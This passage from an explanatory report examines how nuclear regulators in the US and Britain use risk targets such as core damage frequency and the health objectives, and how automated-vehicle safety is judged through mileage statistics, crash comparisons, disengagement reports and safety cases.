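The NRC relies on the substitutes mainly when a plant's owner wants to change something its license covers, such as how often it tests a generator. Owners can support such a request with a PRA under Regulatory Guide 1.174, a voluntary guide the NRC first issued in 1998.

| Calculated increase in CDF per year | Calculated increase in LERF per year | The NRC's normal response |
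|---|---|---|
| Under 10^-6 | Under 10^-7 | Considers the request, usually without needing the plant's total |
| 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | Considers it only if the total CDF is below 10^-4 and the total LERF below 10^-5 |
| Over 10^-5 | Over 10^-6 | Would not normally consider it |

Suppose the owner of the plant in the event tree wants to test its generators less often, which would raise each one's chance of failing from 2% to 2.15%. If the analysts assume independent failures, the CDF rises by 7.8×10^-7 and the request falls in the first row. If they include the common cause, it rises by 2.5×10^-6 and the owner must also show that the plant's total risk is low enough.

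A small increase is only one of five conditions. The change must also comply with existing regulations, keep adequate safety margins, preserve defense in depth, and come with a plan for monitoring its effects. Defense in depth means several layers of protection, so that people remain safe if one layer fails. In the current version of the guide, from 2018, the NRC explains that these layers protect against unforeseen failures, which a PRA therefore omits. It also describes the lines between the rows as "intentionally blurry", to leave its staff discretion. But where owners may approve their own changes, they must treat the limits as firm and send anything above them to the NRC. This makes sense, because discretion is much riskier when the person using it benefits from the result.

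In the draft guide *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (1997), NRC staff considered letting owners drop any measure that was neither needed for adequate protection nor worth its cost. They decided to allow only small increases in risk, because PRA results are uncertain and new safety problems kept appearing even in a mature industry. Some commenters found the 10^-4 guideline too strict and wanted to use the health objectives directly. In *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* (1998), the NRC kept the guideline but added the lenient first row of the table.

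According to the same notice, the 10^-5 limit on CDF increases comes from the NRC's rules for imposing new requirements on existing plants. A safety problem that adds less than 10^-5 to the CDF is normally too small to justify analyzing a new requirement, provided the plant can contain an accident reasonably well. This gives owners another reason to want a low calculated CDF, since no improvement could reduce the CDF by 10^-5 at a plant where the calculated total is 8×10^-6. The NRC can still act if it finds that the public lacks adequate protection, whatever the calculated CDF.

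### Britain's targets and its duty to go further

The United Kingdom's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses an upper level and a lower objective for risk. For a person off the site, the yearly risk of death from accidents at the site has an upper level of 10^-4 and an objective of 10^-6. For accidents that would kill 100 people or more, immediately or eventually, the figures are 10^-5 and 10^-7. Inspectors use the upper level to identify risks that need urgent attention, and they do not normally press for further reductions once a risk is below the objective.

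None of these accident figures is a legal limit. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 court case about a coal mine, that phrase has meant that an employer must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An operator that has met the lower objective still has this duty.

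Suppose a £10 million measure would cut the frequency of a £20 billion accident by 10^-5 a year for 40 years. The expected benefit is 10^-5 × 40 × £20 billion = £8 million. The cost is 1.25 times the benefit, which is hardly grossly disproportionate, so the operator should pay. If its PRA gave a reduction of only 10^-6 a year, the cost would be 12.5 times the benefit and the operator could probably refuse. The British system therefore gives operators less reason to get the total risk just below a threshold, but they can still gain by underestimating the benefit of an improvement.

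In 1980 the Advisory Committee proposed a similar arrangement for the United States, with pairs of upper and lower limits and a duty to make risks as low as reasonably achievable. The NRC removed that duty from its qualitative goals in 1983. Unlike the US targets, the British ones apply to the whole site instead of each reactor, and their target for 100 deaths makes it harder to justify a plant near a large city.

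### What the accident record can test

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents in that time severely damaged the cores of five large reactors: Three Mile Island Unit 2 in 1979, Chernobyl Unit 4 in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi Units 1 to 3 in 2011. That is one accident per 6,700 reactor-years or so (1.5×10^-4 per reactor-year), or one damaged reactor per 4,000 reactor-years (2.5×10^-4). These figures exclude partial fuel melting at some early plants, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

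The next table shows how likely this record would be at different average accident frequencies. Fukushima counts as one accident because its three meltdowns had the same cause.

| Average frequency per reactor-year | Expected accidents in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 2 | 32% |
| 4×10^-5 (Surry's calculated CDF) | 0.8 | 5% |
| 10^-5 | 0.2 | 0.1% |

The record is consistent with an average of 10^-4, the NRC's target. It is very hard to reconcile with an average of 10^-5.

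Defenders of plant-specific estimates object to pooling such different reactors. Chernobyl's design was unstable at low power and had no Western-style containment building, and US plants changed their equipment and training after Three Mile Island. In their view, the pooled rate describes a mixture of plants that no longer exists. The objection is fair, but restricting the comparison leaves too little data. The United States has had one such accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 5×10^-6 to 1.1×10^-3, wide enough to include almost any published CDF.

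Critics reply that every accident has special features in hindsight, so anyone who excludes accidents for that reason will never find evidence against a PRA. The pooled record also includes causes that analysts had missed. In its study of Surry and four other plants, the NRC noted that years of operation and analysis had uncovered failures, including common-cause failures, that the first full PRA in 1975 had recognized less well. But the same experience had also uncovered new ways for operators to stop an accident.

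Pooled history limits what the average of all the estimates can be, but it cannot refute the estimate for any one plant. Suppose that 380 of 400 reactors have a true CDF of 10^-5 and the other 20 have a true CDF of 3×10^-3. The average is 1.6×10^-4, close to the historical rate, so most plants could be as safe as their owners calculate. But a PRA that left out the main hazard at one of the 20 would also give a low CDF.

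### Fukushima

Fukushima Daiichi seems to have been such a plant. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut its grid connection, and a tsunami about 14 meters high then flooded the site. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a tsunami of less than 6 meters. The water disabled almost all the backup generators and much of the electrical equipment. Japanese PRAs at the time mainly covered failures that begin inside a plant, such as broken pipes, and did not include tsunamis.

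Suppose the event tree omits a flood that, once in 1,000 years, disables the grid connection and every generator, and nobody can restore power in time. Including this flood would add 10^-3 to the CDF, about 34 times the 2.9×10^-5 from the original path. Better data on generator failures would never reveal the omission. A frequency of 1 in 1,000 years is plausible for that coast, where an earthquake in 869 caused a very large tsunami.

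The accident also exposed a weakness in measuring risk one reactor at a time. If three reactors on one site each have a CDF of 10^-5 and their accidents are independent, the chance of all three melting in the same year is 10^-15. If a quarter of each reactor's CDF instead comes from a flood that reaches all three, the chance is at least 2.5×10^-6, over two billion times higher. At Fukushima, accidents at some reactors also made conditions worse at others. The explosion at Unit 1 damaged the cables that workers had laid to restore power to Unit 2, and hydrogen from Unit 3 later exploded in the building of Unit 4.

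The US health objectives would have reflected little of the damage from the Fukushima accident. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, but about 134,000 people were initially evacuated, and the authorities later linked more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the evacuation and its aftermath. The NRC has no goal for contaminated land. In 2000, its staff considered such a goal but found the methods for predicting contamination too weak. After Fukushima, the commissioners chose to update their guidance on cost-benefit analysis instead of developing a new policy on property damage. Japan's new regulator did set an interim limit on releases of cesium-137, the main substance that kept people off their land for years.

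### Do analysts adjust a PRA until it meets the target?

The evidence for this is limited. There seems to be no nuclear equivalent of the studies in which several banks estimated the default risk of the same borrower, and a reactor's CDF cannot be checked for errors against daily results.

The NRC's guide does leave room for a subtler bias. It acknowledges that a PRA's simplifications can make the result too high or too low, and that more detailed modelling could show which. But the NRC expects this extra work to be necessary "only when the decision boundaries are challenged." Suppose a PRA gives a CDF of 1.3×10^-4. The owner looks for overcautious assumptions, finds one that adds 4×10^-5, corrects it and reports 9×10^-5. If the model also contains an optimistic assumption that lowers the result by 3×10^-5, the correct figure is 1.2×10^-4, but nobody has a reason to look for the second error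 once the result is below the decision boundary. Reported figures will therefore tend to be too low even if every correction is honest.

It is hard to say how often this happens. Peer reviewers check PRAs, and NRC staff look more closely at results near the boundaries, which should catch some one-sided corrections. Many plants also have less need to adjust anything. In the NRC's study of Surry and four other plants, all five were well below the health objectives. But the industry has influenced how good a PRA has to be. When the NRC proposed a detailed reference on PRA methods in 1997, many commenters called it excessive for simple requests, and the agency removed it from the final guide. Their objection was reasonable, since a small change doesn't need a perfect model, but removing the reference left staff to judge PRA quality case by case until a formal standard was available.

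Fukushima is the best-documented case of a company not acting on an unwelcome calculation. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers estimated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters at the site. Managers asked outside experts to study the method further, and by 2011 the company had built no new defenses against such a wave. Japan had no binding risk target at the time. TEPCO's managers already had reasons to doubt a result that would be expensive to act on, and a mandated target would have given them another reason.

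## Why the US nuclear regulator declined to write one risk metric into law

The NRC came close to creating a binding risk target in 2023. Its staff had drafted a licensing rule for new kinds of reactors that would have required every applicant to meet the quantitative health objectives (QHOs), the 1986 goals for the added risk of death near a plant. In March 2024 the agency's commissioners rejected that requirement. They told the staff to let each applicant propose its own measure of total risk, and the final rule of March 2026 allows this.

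### What the metric was meant to replace

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that would suit any reactor technology. The agency responded with Part 53 of its regulations, which developers can use instead of the older Parts 50 and 52. The older rules developed around large light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. They consist largely of detailed requirements for equipment and procedures, and developers of other kinds of reactors have to request exemptions from many of them.

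White argues that a rule with fewer detailed requirements needs a measure of total risk. The calculated core damage frequencies of US plants differ relatively little, even though nobody had to calculate them before the plants were built. He attributes this to the detailed requirements, which limited risk indirectly. His comparison covers only accidents that start inside a plant running at power, so it leaves out floods like the one at Fukushima. Still, if the NRC drops many of those requirements, something else has to limit total risk.

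Dose limits can't do this alone, because they apply to normal operation and to one credible accident at a time. Under the Licensing Modernization Project, an industry-led method that the NRC endorsed in 2020, analysts can generally set aside accident sequences with a frequency below 5×10^-7 a year. Suppose a plant has 1,000 such sequences, each with a frequency of 4×10^-7 a year. Each could be set aside, and only a measure that adds them up would show that their combined frequency is 4×10^-4 a year, or once in 2,500 years.

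### Four votes against the health objectives

NRC staff included the QHOs as a requirement in drafts from 2020 onward and sent the commissioners a full proposal in March 2023. White summarizes the four votes. His own think tank had asked the NRC to replace the requirement, so he is not a neutral source, but his account shows clear differences between the commissioners:

- Commissioner Wright wanted each applicant to define one or more risk metrics. These could be the QHOs, the CDF or something new that the applicant could justify.
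- Commissioner Caputo wanted the QHOs out of the rule altogether. She would have kept them as "a gauge of safety significance", citing earlier decisions to treat them as one factor among several and the difficulty of applying them to advanced reactors.
- Commissioner Crowell wanted a more general metric. He argued that Parts 50 and 52 need no measure of total risk because their detailed requirements together make the case for safety. He also wanted the public to be able to examine what applicants proposed.
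- Chair Hanson wanted applicants to define a "comprehensive risk metric". He thought that making the QHOs the only option could be "unnecessarily inflexible".

All four opposed making the QHOs mandatory, but three still wanted the rule to require some measure of total risk. The dispute was mainly about whether one quantity, and the method needed to calculate it, would suit every reactor. White reports no objection to the 0.1% level itself.

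In their instructions of March 4, 2024, the commissioners asked for a "comprehensive plant risk metric" that would approximate a plant's total risk and form one part of a wider set of requirements. The resulting rule requires applicants to have a risk metric but doesn't specify which one. Each applicant proposes a metric and a threshold for it, which the NRC calls a "risk performance objective", and the NRC must find both acceptable.

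### Why one quantity does not fit every reactor

In a light-water reactor, core damage means that solid fuel overheats and starts to break down or melt. In many molten salt reactors, the fuel is already liquid, dissolved in hot salt. The NRC (2026) acknowledged in its replies to comments on the proposed rule that core damage may be impossible to define meaningfully for such a reactor.

The calculation that links the numerical targets to the quantitative health objectives assumes a severe accident at a large light-water plant. White thinks this assumption may be too cautious for a reactor that holds far less radioactive material, or whose fuel particles have coatings that retain it.

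The QHOs avoid both problems because a death means the same thing for any reactor. But showing that a plant meets them normally takes a full Level 3 PRA, which is harder than calculating any of the substitutes, each of which assumes a particular kind of plant.

Some developers also hope to demonstrate safety without calculating accident frequencies in detail. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's main lobby group, told the NRC that several microreactor developers expect no credible accident to give anyone off-site a radiation dose above 100 rem. That is the lowest dose at which the NRC counted early deaths in its 2007 study. If the developers are right, their plants would meet the prompt-death objective no matter how often accidents happened.

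This depends on having thought of every credible accident. In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter mainly about other rules, the NRC's expert advisers on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gave an example of an accident a developer might miss. In some microreactors, a power surge without an emergency shutdown could do much more harm than a loss of cooling. A developer that treated loss of cooling as the worst case would then report too low a dose, however carefully it calculated.

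The NRC still gave applicants more choice of method. They can use a PRA, another systematic risk evaluation or a combination, according to the NRC's overview of the final rule, *Part 53*. NRC staff made this change in response to comments on the proposed rule, but kept the requirement for a comprehensive metric.

### Critics who found the rule too vague

The NRC received 152 submissions on the proposed rule. Critics with quite different aims complained that it was vague.

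The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticizes the NRC for weak safety rules, called the metric requirement subjective. It worried that the NRC would find it harder to ensure that new reactors were as safe as existing ones.

The choice of metric can decide whether a plant passes. Suppose a small reactor has a severe accident once in 1,000 years on average, and each accident gives a person nearby a 0.0004 chance of dying of cancer. The yearly risk to that person is 10^-3 × 0.0004 = 4×10^-7, a fifth of the limit under the cancer objective. But the accident frequency is ten times the 10^-4 target for core damage. A developer of this reactor would prefer to be judged on deaths. NRC staff can reject its proposal, but they would need to justify the rejection without a numerical limit in the rule to cite.

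The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank that supports nuclear power, also wanted more certainty, but for the sake of applicants. It made three main objections:

- The NRC's own metrics took many years of research, consultation and approval. A company could not realistically develop a new one within a single application, so applicants would fall back on the QHOs that the commissioners had rejected.
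- The NRC used terms such as "adequate protection", "appropriate level of safety" and "acceptable risk" without making clear what was "safe enough". Similar applicants might therefore have to meet different standards, which the institute considered a legal defect.
- If a metric really captured a plant's total risk, meeting it should be enough to show that the plant was safe. The institute found it "counterintuitive" that the NRC treated it as only one element of the decision.

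The industry disagreed on a remedy. NEI and another trade group wanted the metric in guidance instead of the rule, so that the NRC could adapt it to different designs. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), White's think tank, wanted to keep it in the rule as added assurance of overall safety, but with more freedom to use qualitative evidence. One member of the public asked for a set of numbers.

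The NRC answered that it deliberately distinguishes "adequate protection", the legal minimum for the plant as a whole, from an "appropriate level of safety", the standard for the applicant's metric. No single requirement determines whether a plant is safe enough. The agency also declined to move the metric into guidance, because that would remove a foundation of the new rule and make licensing less predictable.

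This is a good answer to the argument that passing the metric should be enough. A PRA that leaves out a major flood understates the total risk, and applicants would gain even more from a low number if it were the only test. Part 53 has other safeguards. For example, an applicant may not rely solely on one engineered feature, human action or program to handle events ranging from anticipated malfunctions to very unlikely accidents.

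The answer is less convincing on consistency. Two applicants that meet all the other requirements can still face different limits on total risk. The metric also matters more than in Parts 50 and 52, because the NRC left out some of the older fixed requirements, including the single failure criterion, under which a safety system must still work if any one component fails. The NRC expects risk evaluation, defense in depth and monitoring to make up for this, but all three leave more to judgment than the old criterion did.

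### The 25% trigger for reviewing plant changes

The NRC did propose a fixed number elsewhere in Part 53. Owners would have needed the agency's approval for a plant change that reduced a safety margin by 25%. A safety margin is the distance between a calculated result and the limit it must not exceed.

Romney Duffey, who commented as an individual, warned that designers would choose how much margin to build in or claim so that later changes would not cross the threshold for another review. He preferred letting owners justify changes case by case, which would give them a reason to improve their margins and reduce uncertainty.

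Suppose the limit is 100 and the designer's best estimate is 60, which leaves a margin of 40. A later change that raises the result to 70 cuts the margin by a quarter, so the owner needs approval. If the designer had put a cautious 75 in the license documents, the claimed margin would be 25, and the same change would not need approval because the result would stay below the stated figure. A firm that expects to make changes therefore has a reason to claim less margin than it has.

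A percentage trigger could also have the opposite effect and lead some owners to exaggerate their margins. A plant with a claimed margin of 10 would need approval for a change of 2.5, while one claiming 40 could use almost 10 before needing it. In both cases, the NRC would learn less about the true margin. These were predictions from the arithmetic, since no plant had operated under the rule.

Duffey also asked whether the threshold allowed for uncertainty in the calculated margins. The NRC's mean CDF estimate for the Surry plant is 4×10^-5, which is 6×10^-5 below the 10^-4 target, and a quarter of that margin is 1.5×10^-5. But the uncertainty range runs from 6.8×10^-6 to 1.3×10^-4, so a change large enough to trigger a review could easily be smaller than the error in the estimate.

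The NRC agreed that a specific percentage might cause "implementation issues", revised the criterion and left the matter to guidance. It did not say whether it accepted the point about incentives. In June 2026, it issued *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2026), a final guide that describes one acceptable way to evaluate changes.

### Fixed numbers for changes under the older rules

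For plants licensed under the older rules, the NRC is moving the other way. In July 2026, it proposed to let owners approve more of their own changes on the basis of calculated risk. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards lists the limits:

| | Largest increase from the change, per reactor-year | Limit on the plant's total, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage frequency (CDF) | 5×10^-7 | 10^-4 |
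| Large early release frequency (LERF) | 5×10^-8 | 10^-5 |

The NRC would consider other metrics for reactors that do not use ordinary water. Fixed numbers are easier to defend for the existing plants, which are fairly similar and have decades of experience with PRAs, but they create an incentive to stay just below the limit. In the earlier generator example, testing less often raised each generator's chance of failure from 2% to 2.15%. If failures were independent, this added 7.8×10^-7 to the CDF, which is over the new limit. If the owner instead lets the chance rise first to 2.07% and later to 2.15%, the two steps add 3.6×10^-7 and 4.2×10^-7, and both would pass if inspectors judged each change separately.

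Owners would also have to maintain adequate safety margins and defense in depth, but the committee found little guidance on how to judge either. NRC staff currently check these judgments when they review an owner's request. The committee therefore recommended that staff focus on these judgments in early audits of changes that owners approve themselves.

### Whether guidance can fix a metric in practice

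On August 20, 2026, the NRC published a draft guide, DG-1443, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026). It describes ways of developing a metric and its threshold that staff would accept under Part 53. Comments were due by September 21, and no final version seems to have been published by early December. In August, the agency also sought comment on *Evaluations of Risk Assessments for Risk-Informed Decision-Making for Regulatory Applications* (2026), draft instructions for the staff who review applicants' risk assessments.

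An applicant can propose an alternative to an NRC guide without requesting an exemption, and the agency can revise a guide much faster than a rule. The Part 53 rule took seven years from the act of Congress to the final text. The NRC therefore rejects the Breakthrough Institute's prediction that the QHOs will become a requirement in practice. It lists them as one acceptable approach and has promised guidance on others.

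The institute's prediction is still plausible. Suppose a new metric would save a developer $5 million in analysis but has a 20% chance of delaying its license by a year, at a cost of $40 million. The expected cost of the delay is $8 million, so the developer should use a metric that the NRC has already accepted. The 10^-4 benchmark for core damage also supports the prediction, since it became a normal reference point for judging plant changes without ever being a licensing standard.

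The Licensing Modernization Project makes the QHOs an even more likely choice. The NRC based much of Part 53 on this method, in which developers already compare a plant's total risk with the QHOs. Applicants will have a real choice if DG-1443 leads to several accepted metrics that suit different reactors, but most will probably choose the QHOs if it describes them in detail and the alternatives only in general terms.

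No one appears to have applied under Part 53 yet, so there is little evidence of what applicants will do. Long Mott, a planned Texas plant with four gas-cooled reactors, is the kind of design for which Congress wanted new rules, but its developer applied under Part 50, before Part 53 was final. Each reactor would have a thermal output of 200 megawatts, about a twelfth of that of Surry Unit 1, the plant used to link the CDF target to the QHOs. In October 2026, NRC staff completed the *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026) for Long Mott and recommended that the commissioners make the safety findings needed for a construction permit.

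Also in October, the NRC amended Parts 50 and 53 to make it easier for applicants to rely on earlier approvals of the same design by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. Developers with such an approval may have less need to develop new risk metrics. The first few applicants under Part 53 could strongly influence later ones, because each metric the NRC accepts gives later applicants a safer choice than inventing their own.

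## Automated vehicles: from counting miles and disengagements to safety cases

Regulators of automated vehicles have no equivalent of the 8% capital ratio or the 10^-4 benchmark for core damage. The natural candidate is a crash rate, but a developer can measure one only after its cars have driven a very long way. For more than a decade, until April 2026, California collected a figure that was available sooner, which was how often test drivers had to take over from the software. California and the United Nations now ask developers for a safety case, an argument that their vehicles are safe.

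### How many miles would prove a crash rate

In 2016, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the US death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. If p is the chance of a death on any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5% for a car that is only as safe as human drivers:

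(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) = −2.996 / (−1.09×10^-8) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover this distance.

This is the best case, because it assumes nobody dies during the test. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two deaths to 578 million. A safe fleet can also fail the test by bad luck. If its true death rate is half the human rate, it has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. At a fifth of the human rate, the chance is only 55%.

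More ambitious claims require much more driving. To estimate a death rate like the human one to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. RAND estimates that showing a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The inaccuracy matters little here, because a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have about 44 deaths in 5 billion miles. Driverless Future objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, which would raise its 275 million mile figure to 291 million. Neither correction makes the test practical before a launch.

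Injuries are far more common than deaths. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a developer would need only about 3.9 million injury-free miles to show that its cars' injury rate is no higher. But injuries are a good proxy for deaths only if automated cars have roughly the same ratio of injuries to deaths as human drivers. A car that avoids most minor collisions could still make a rare mistake at high speed. Developers also keep changing their software, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

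### Crash rates of driverless cars so far

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly RAND's distance. Nearly all of this evidence arrived after regulators had allowed the service, so it could not have informed their decision. It also doesn't settle the question of deaths. Across all companies, the federal regulator had received reports of two deaths since 2021, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). If both had involved Waymo's driverless cars, RAND's test would require 578 million miles.

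The evidence on injuries is much stronger. The newest peer-reviewed comparison, published in 2025 by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarizes its largest reduction as being in collisions between vehicles at intersections. An earlier paper from the same team covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human baseline. Using the same methods on its longer record, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes. Its figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 for average drivers over the same distance.

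Until July 2026, most of this analysis came from Waymo staff. In January, Zipper (2026) published *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* disagreed but accepted that outside analysis would be more credible.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, leaving out freeways. The study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. Because companies must report even trivial contacts and human drivers often don't report real crashes, the researchers read the description of every incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of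 the 736 crashes they assessed.

On this basis, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, the rate was 3% higher. Nobody died in a Waymo crash in this period, but that is weak evidence of safety, because human drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles and would have a one-in-three chance of having none.

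### Disputes over the human baseline

Waymo and IIHS agree on the direction of the difference but use very different human baselines. The table shows the number of human-driven vehicles in injury crashes per million miles. The middle column adjusts the IIHS figure using Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, which assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police.

| City | IIHS baseline | IIHS baseline with Waymo's correction | Waymo baseline |
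|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The correction is enough to account for the whole gap in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is still 3.6 times as high. Geography probably explains most of the remaining gap. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo uses county data and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes.

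Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below its own baseline but 64% below the corrected IIHS one. Waymo's baseline is probably fairer because it better reflects the streets its cars use, but it also depends more on modelling by Waymo, which benefits from the result. Waymo has fewer injury crashes under either baseline, though the size of the reduction is much less certain.

Empty cars further complicate the comparison, because nobody was in the car in about half of the driverless Waymo crashes that IIHS counted, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang compared more serious crashes across all operators and found that someone was injured in 28% of driverless crashes, against 66% of human ones. Among occupied driverless cars the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people at risk isn't evidence of better driving. It is still a benefit, though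 Teoh and colleagues note that extra traffic from robotaxis could cancel it out.

Crash rates also leave out other harms. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) lists cases of cars blocking emergency vehicles, passing school buses and parking in bike lanes. Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage to compare crash rates. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that there is no common yardstick for the companies' safety claims. A regulator that set a maximum crash rate today could therefore check only Waymo's compliance.

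### California's disengagement reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began requiring disengagement reports in 2014. In cars with a test driver, the rule, set out in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, counted deactivations of the automated mode after the technology failed and takeovers that the driver needed to make for safety. Companies had to report the location and cause of each event, who or what had started it, and the miles each car drove every month, so anyone could divide the miles by the disengagements and rank the companies.

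The DMV never set a passing score. But the ranking was public, and a company could improve its position without improving its software.

Suppose a company's software needs help once every 1,000 miles downtown and once every 20,000 miles in the suburbs. If the company splits 100,000 test miles evenly, it will have about 52 disengagements, or one every 1,900 miles. If it drives 90% of the miles in the suburbs, it will have about 14, or one every 6,900 miles. The second program looks more than three times as good, although its engineers learn less about difficult streets.

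Disengagement counts depend just as much on the instructions given to test drivers. Suppose that, over 100,000 miles, the software gets into 40 situations that would make a careful driver uneasy, two of which would end in a crash if nobody intervened. One company tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and reports 40 disengagements. Another tells them to wait until a collision looks likely, and reports 5. The software is identical, but the second company reports one-eighth as many disengagements, and its drivers have less time to prevent the two crashes. This form of gaming increases the risk to the public, whereas the other examples in this field improve the number without changing the risk.

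Both companies and researchers objected to judging self-driving cars by their disengagements. In 2020 Kyle Vogt, then chief technology officer of the robotaxi company Cruise, publicly called it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial service. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for decades, warned that rewarding low counts would discourage test drivers from intervening. The definition of a disengagement was also unclear, so two honest companies could easily have counted differently. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules describes the old definition as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the old regulation covered only failures and takeovers that safety required.

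The reports also missed most of the driving that affected the public, because they covered only cars with testing permits. Companies logged about 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo, which also has a permit for commercial service, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

The DMV concluded that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and abolished them in rules that it finalized on April 28, 2026. According to the California State Assembly, companies must now report:

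- crashes and total miles, whatever kind of permit they have
- immobilizations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it
- system failures that make a test driver take over
- hard braking by test cars on roads with a limit of at least 35 miles per hour, if the car slows by 3 meters per second or more and brakes harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second

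These measures are better because they cover commercial service and include immobilizations, which capture some of the harm that crash counts miss. The DMV previously learned of immobilizations only from the news and social media. But a company can still influence how many system failures it has by choosing where to test. The definition of a system failure also requires a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably "on a sustained basis", so a car that works as designed but misjudges one gap in traffic may not count. The braking threshold could tempt engineers to cap braking just below 5 meters per second squared, even where harder braking would be safer.

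California also set minimum test distances. An ordinary car must drive 50,000 miles with a test driver before its developer can apply for a driverless permit, and a heavy truck must drive 500,000. At the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, an average driver would have about a 10% chance of a crash in 50,000 miles. The requirement can therefore exclude very poor systems but can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver. The DMV relies partly on the safety case that each developer must now describe to establish that.

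### A safety case for a left turn

British regulators have required safety cases from nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms for decades, and some AI developers have begun to use them too. In a safety case, the developer makes a claim, explains why it follows from more specific claims, and gives evidence for each.

A developer might claim that its car can turn left across oncoming traffic without unreasonable risk at junctions in its service area that have no green arrow. It would argue that the car can hit an oncoming vehicle only if it fails to see the vehicle, accepts too short a gap, or gets stuck halfway. If the turn takes five seconds, the developer wants a two-second margin, and oncoming traffic travels at 45 miles per hour (about 20 meters per second), the car needs to see 7 × 20 = 140 meters down the road.

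| Claim | Evidence | What could make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects oncoming vehicles at least 140 meters away | Track tests and road recordings in daylight, darkness and rain | A waiting truck hides the oncoming lane |
| The car turns only when the gap is at least seven seconds | 30,000 simulated turns without a collision | Real drivers speed up more often than the simulated ones |
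| If a part fails during the turn, the car still clears the lane | Track tests in which engineers disable parts on purpose | One fault disables the main system and its backup |

An assessor can question each row separately, which is impossible with a single crash rate. The safety case is also available before the car carries a passenger.

A safety case still needs numbers, because the assessor has to judge how much evidence is enough. By RAND's formula, 30,000 simulated turns without a collision show, with 95% confidence, that the car collides on fewer than 1 turn in 10,000. A fleet that makes a million such turns a year could still have 100 collisions. To show a rate below 1 in 10 million, the developer needs 30 million simulated turns without a collision. Computers can run that many, but the result applies only to simulated traffic, so the developer also needs evidence that the simulation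 resembles real streets. Someone must also decide what collision rate is acceptable. The safety case therefore replaces one mandated number with many narrower ones, and the developer proposes most of them, much as applicants propose their own risk metric under the new US reactor rule.

Real crashes can later test the argument. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that average human drivers would have had. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23% to 46% as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. Because this is a share of crashes, it doesn't show how often such collisions happen per turn.

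### UL 4600 and the UN regulations of June 2026

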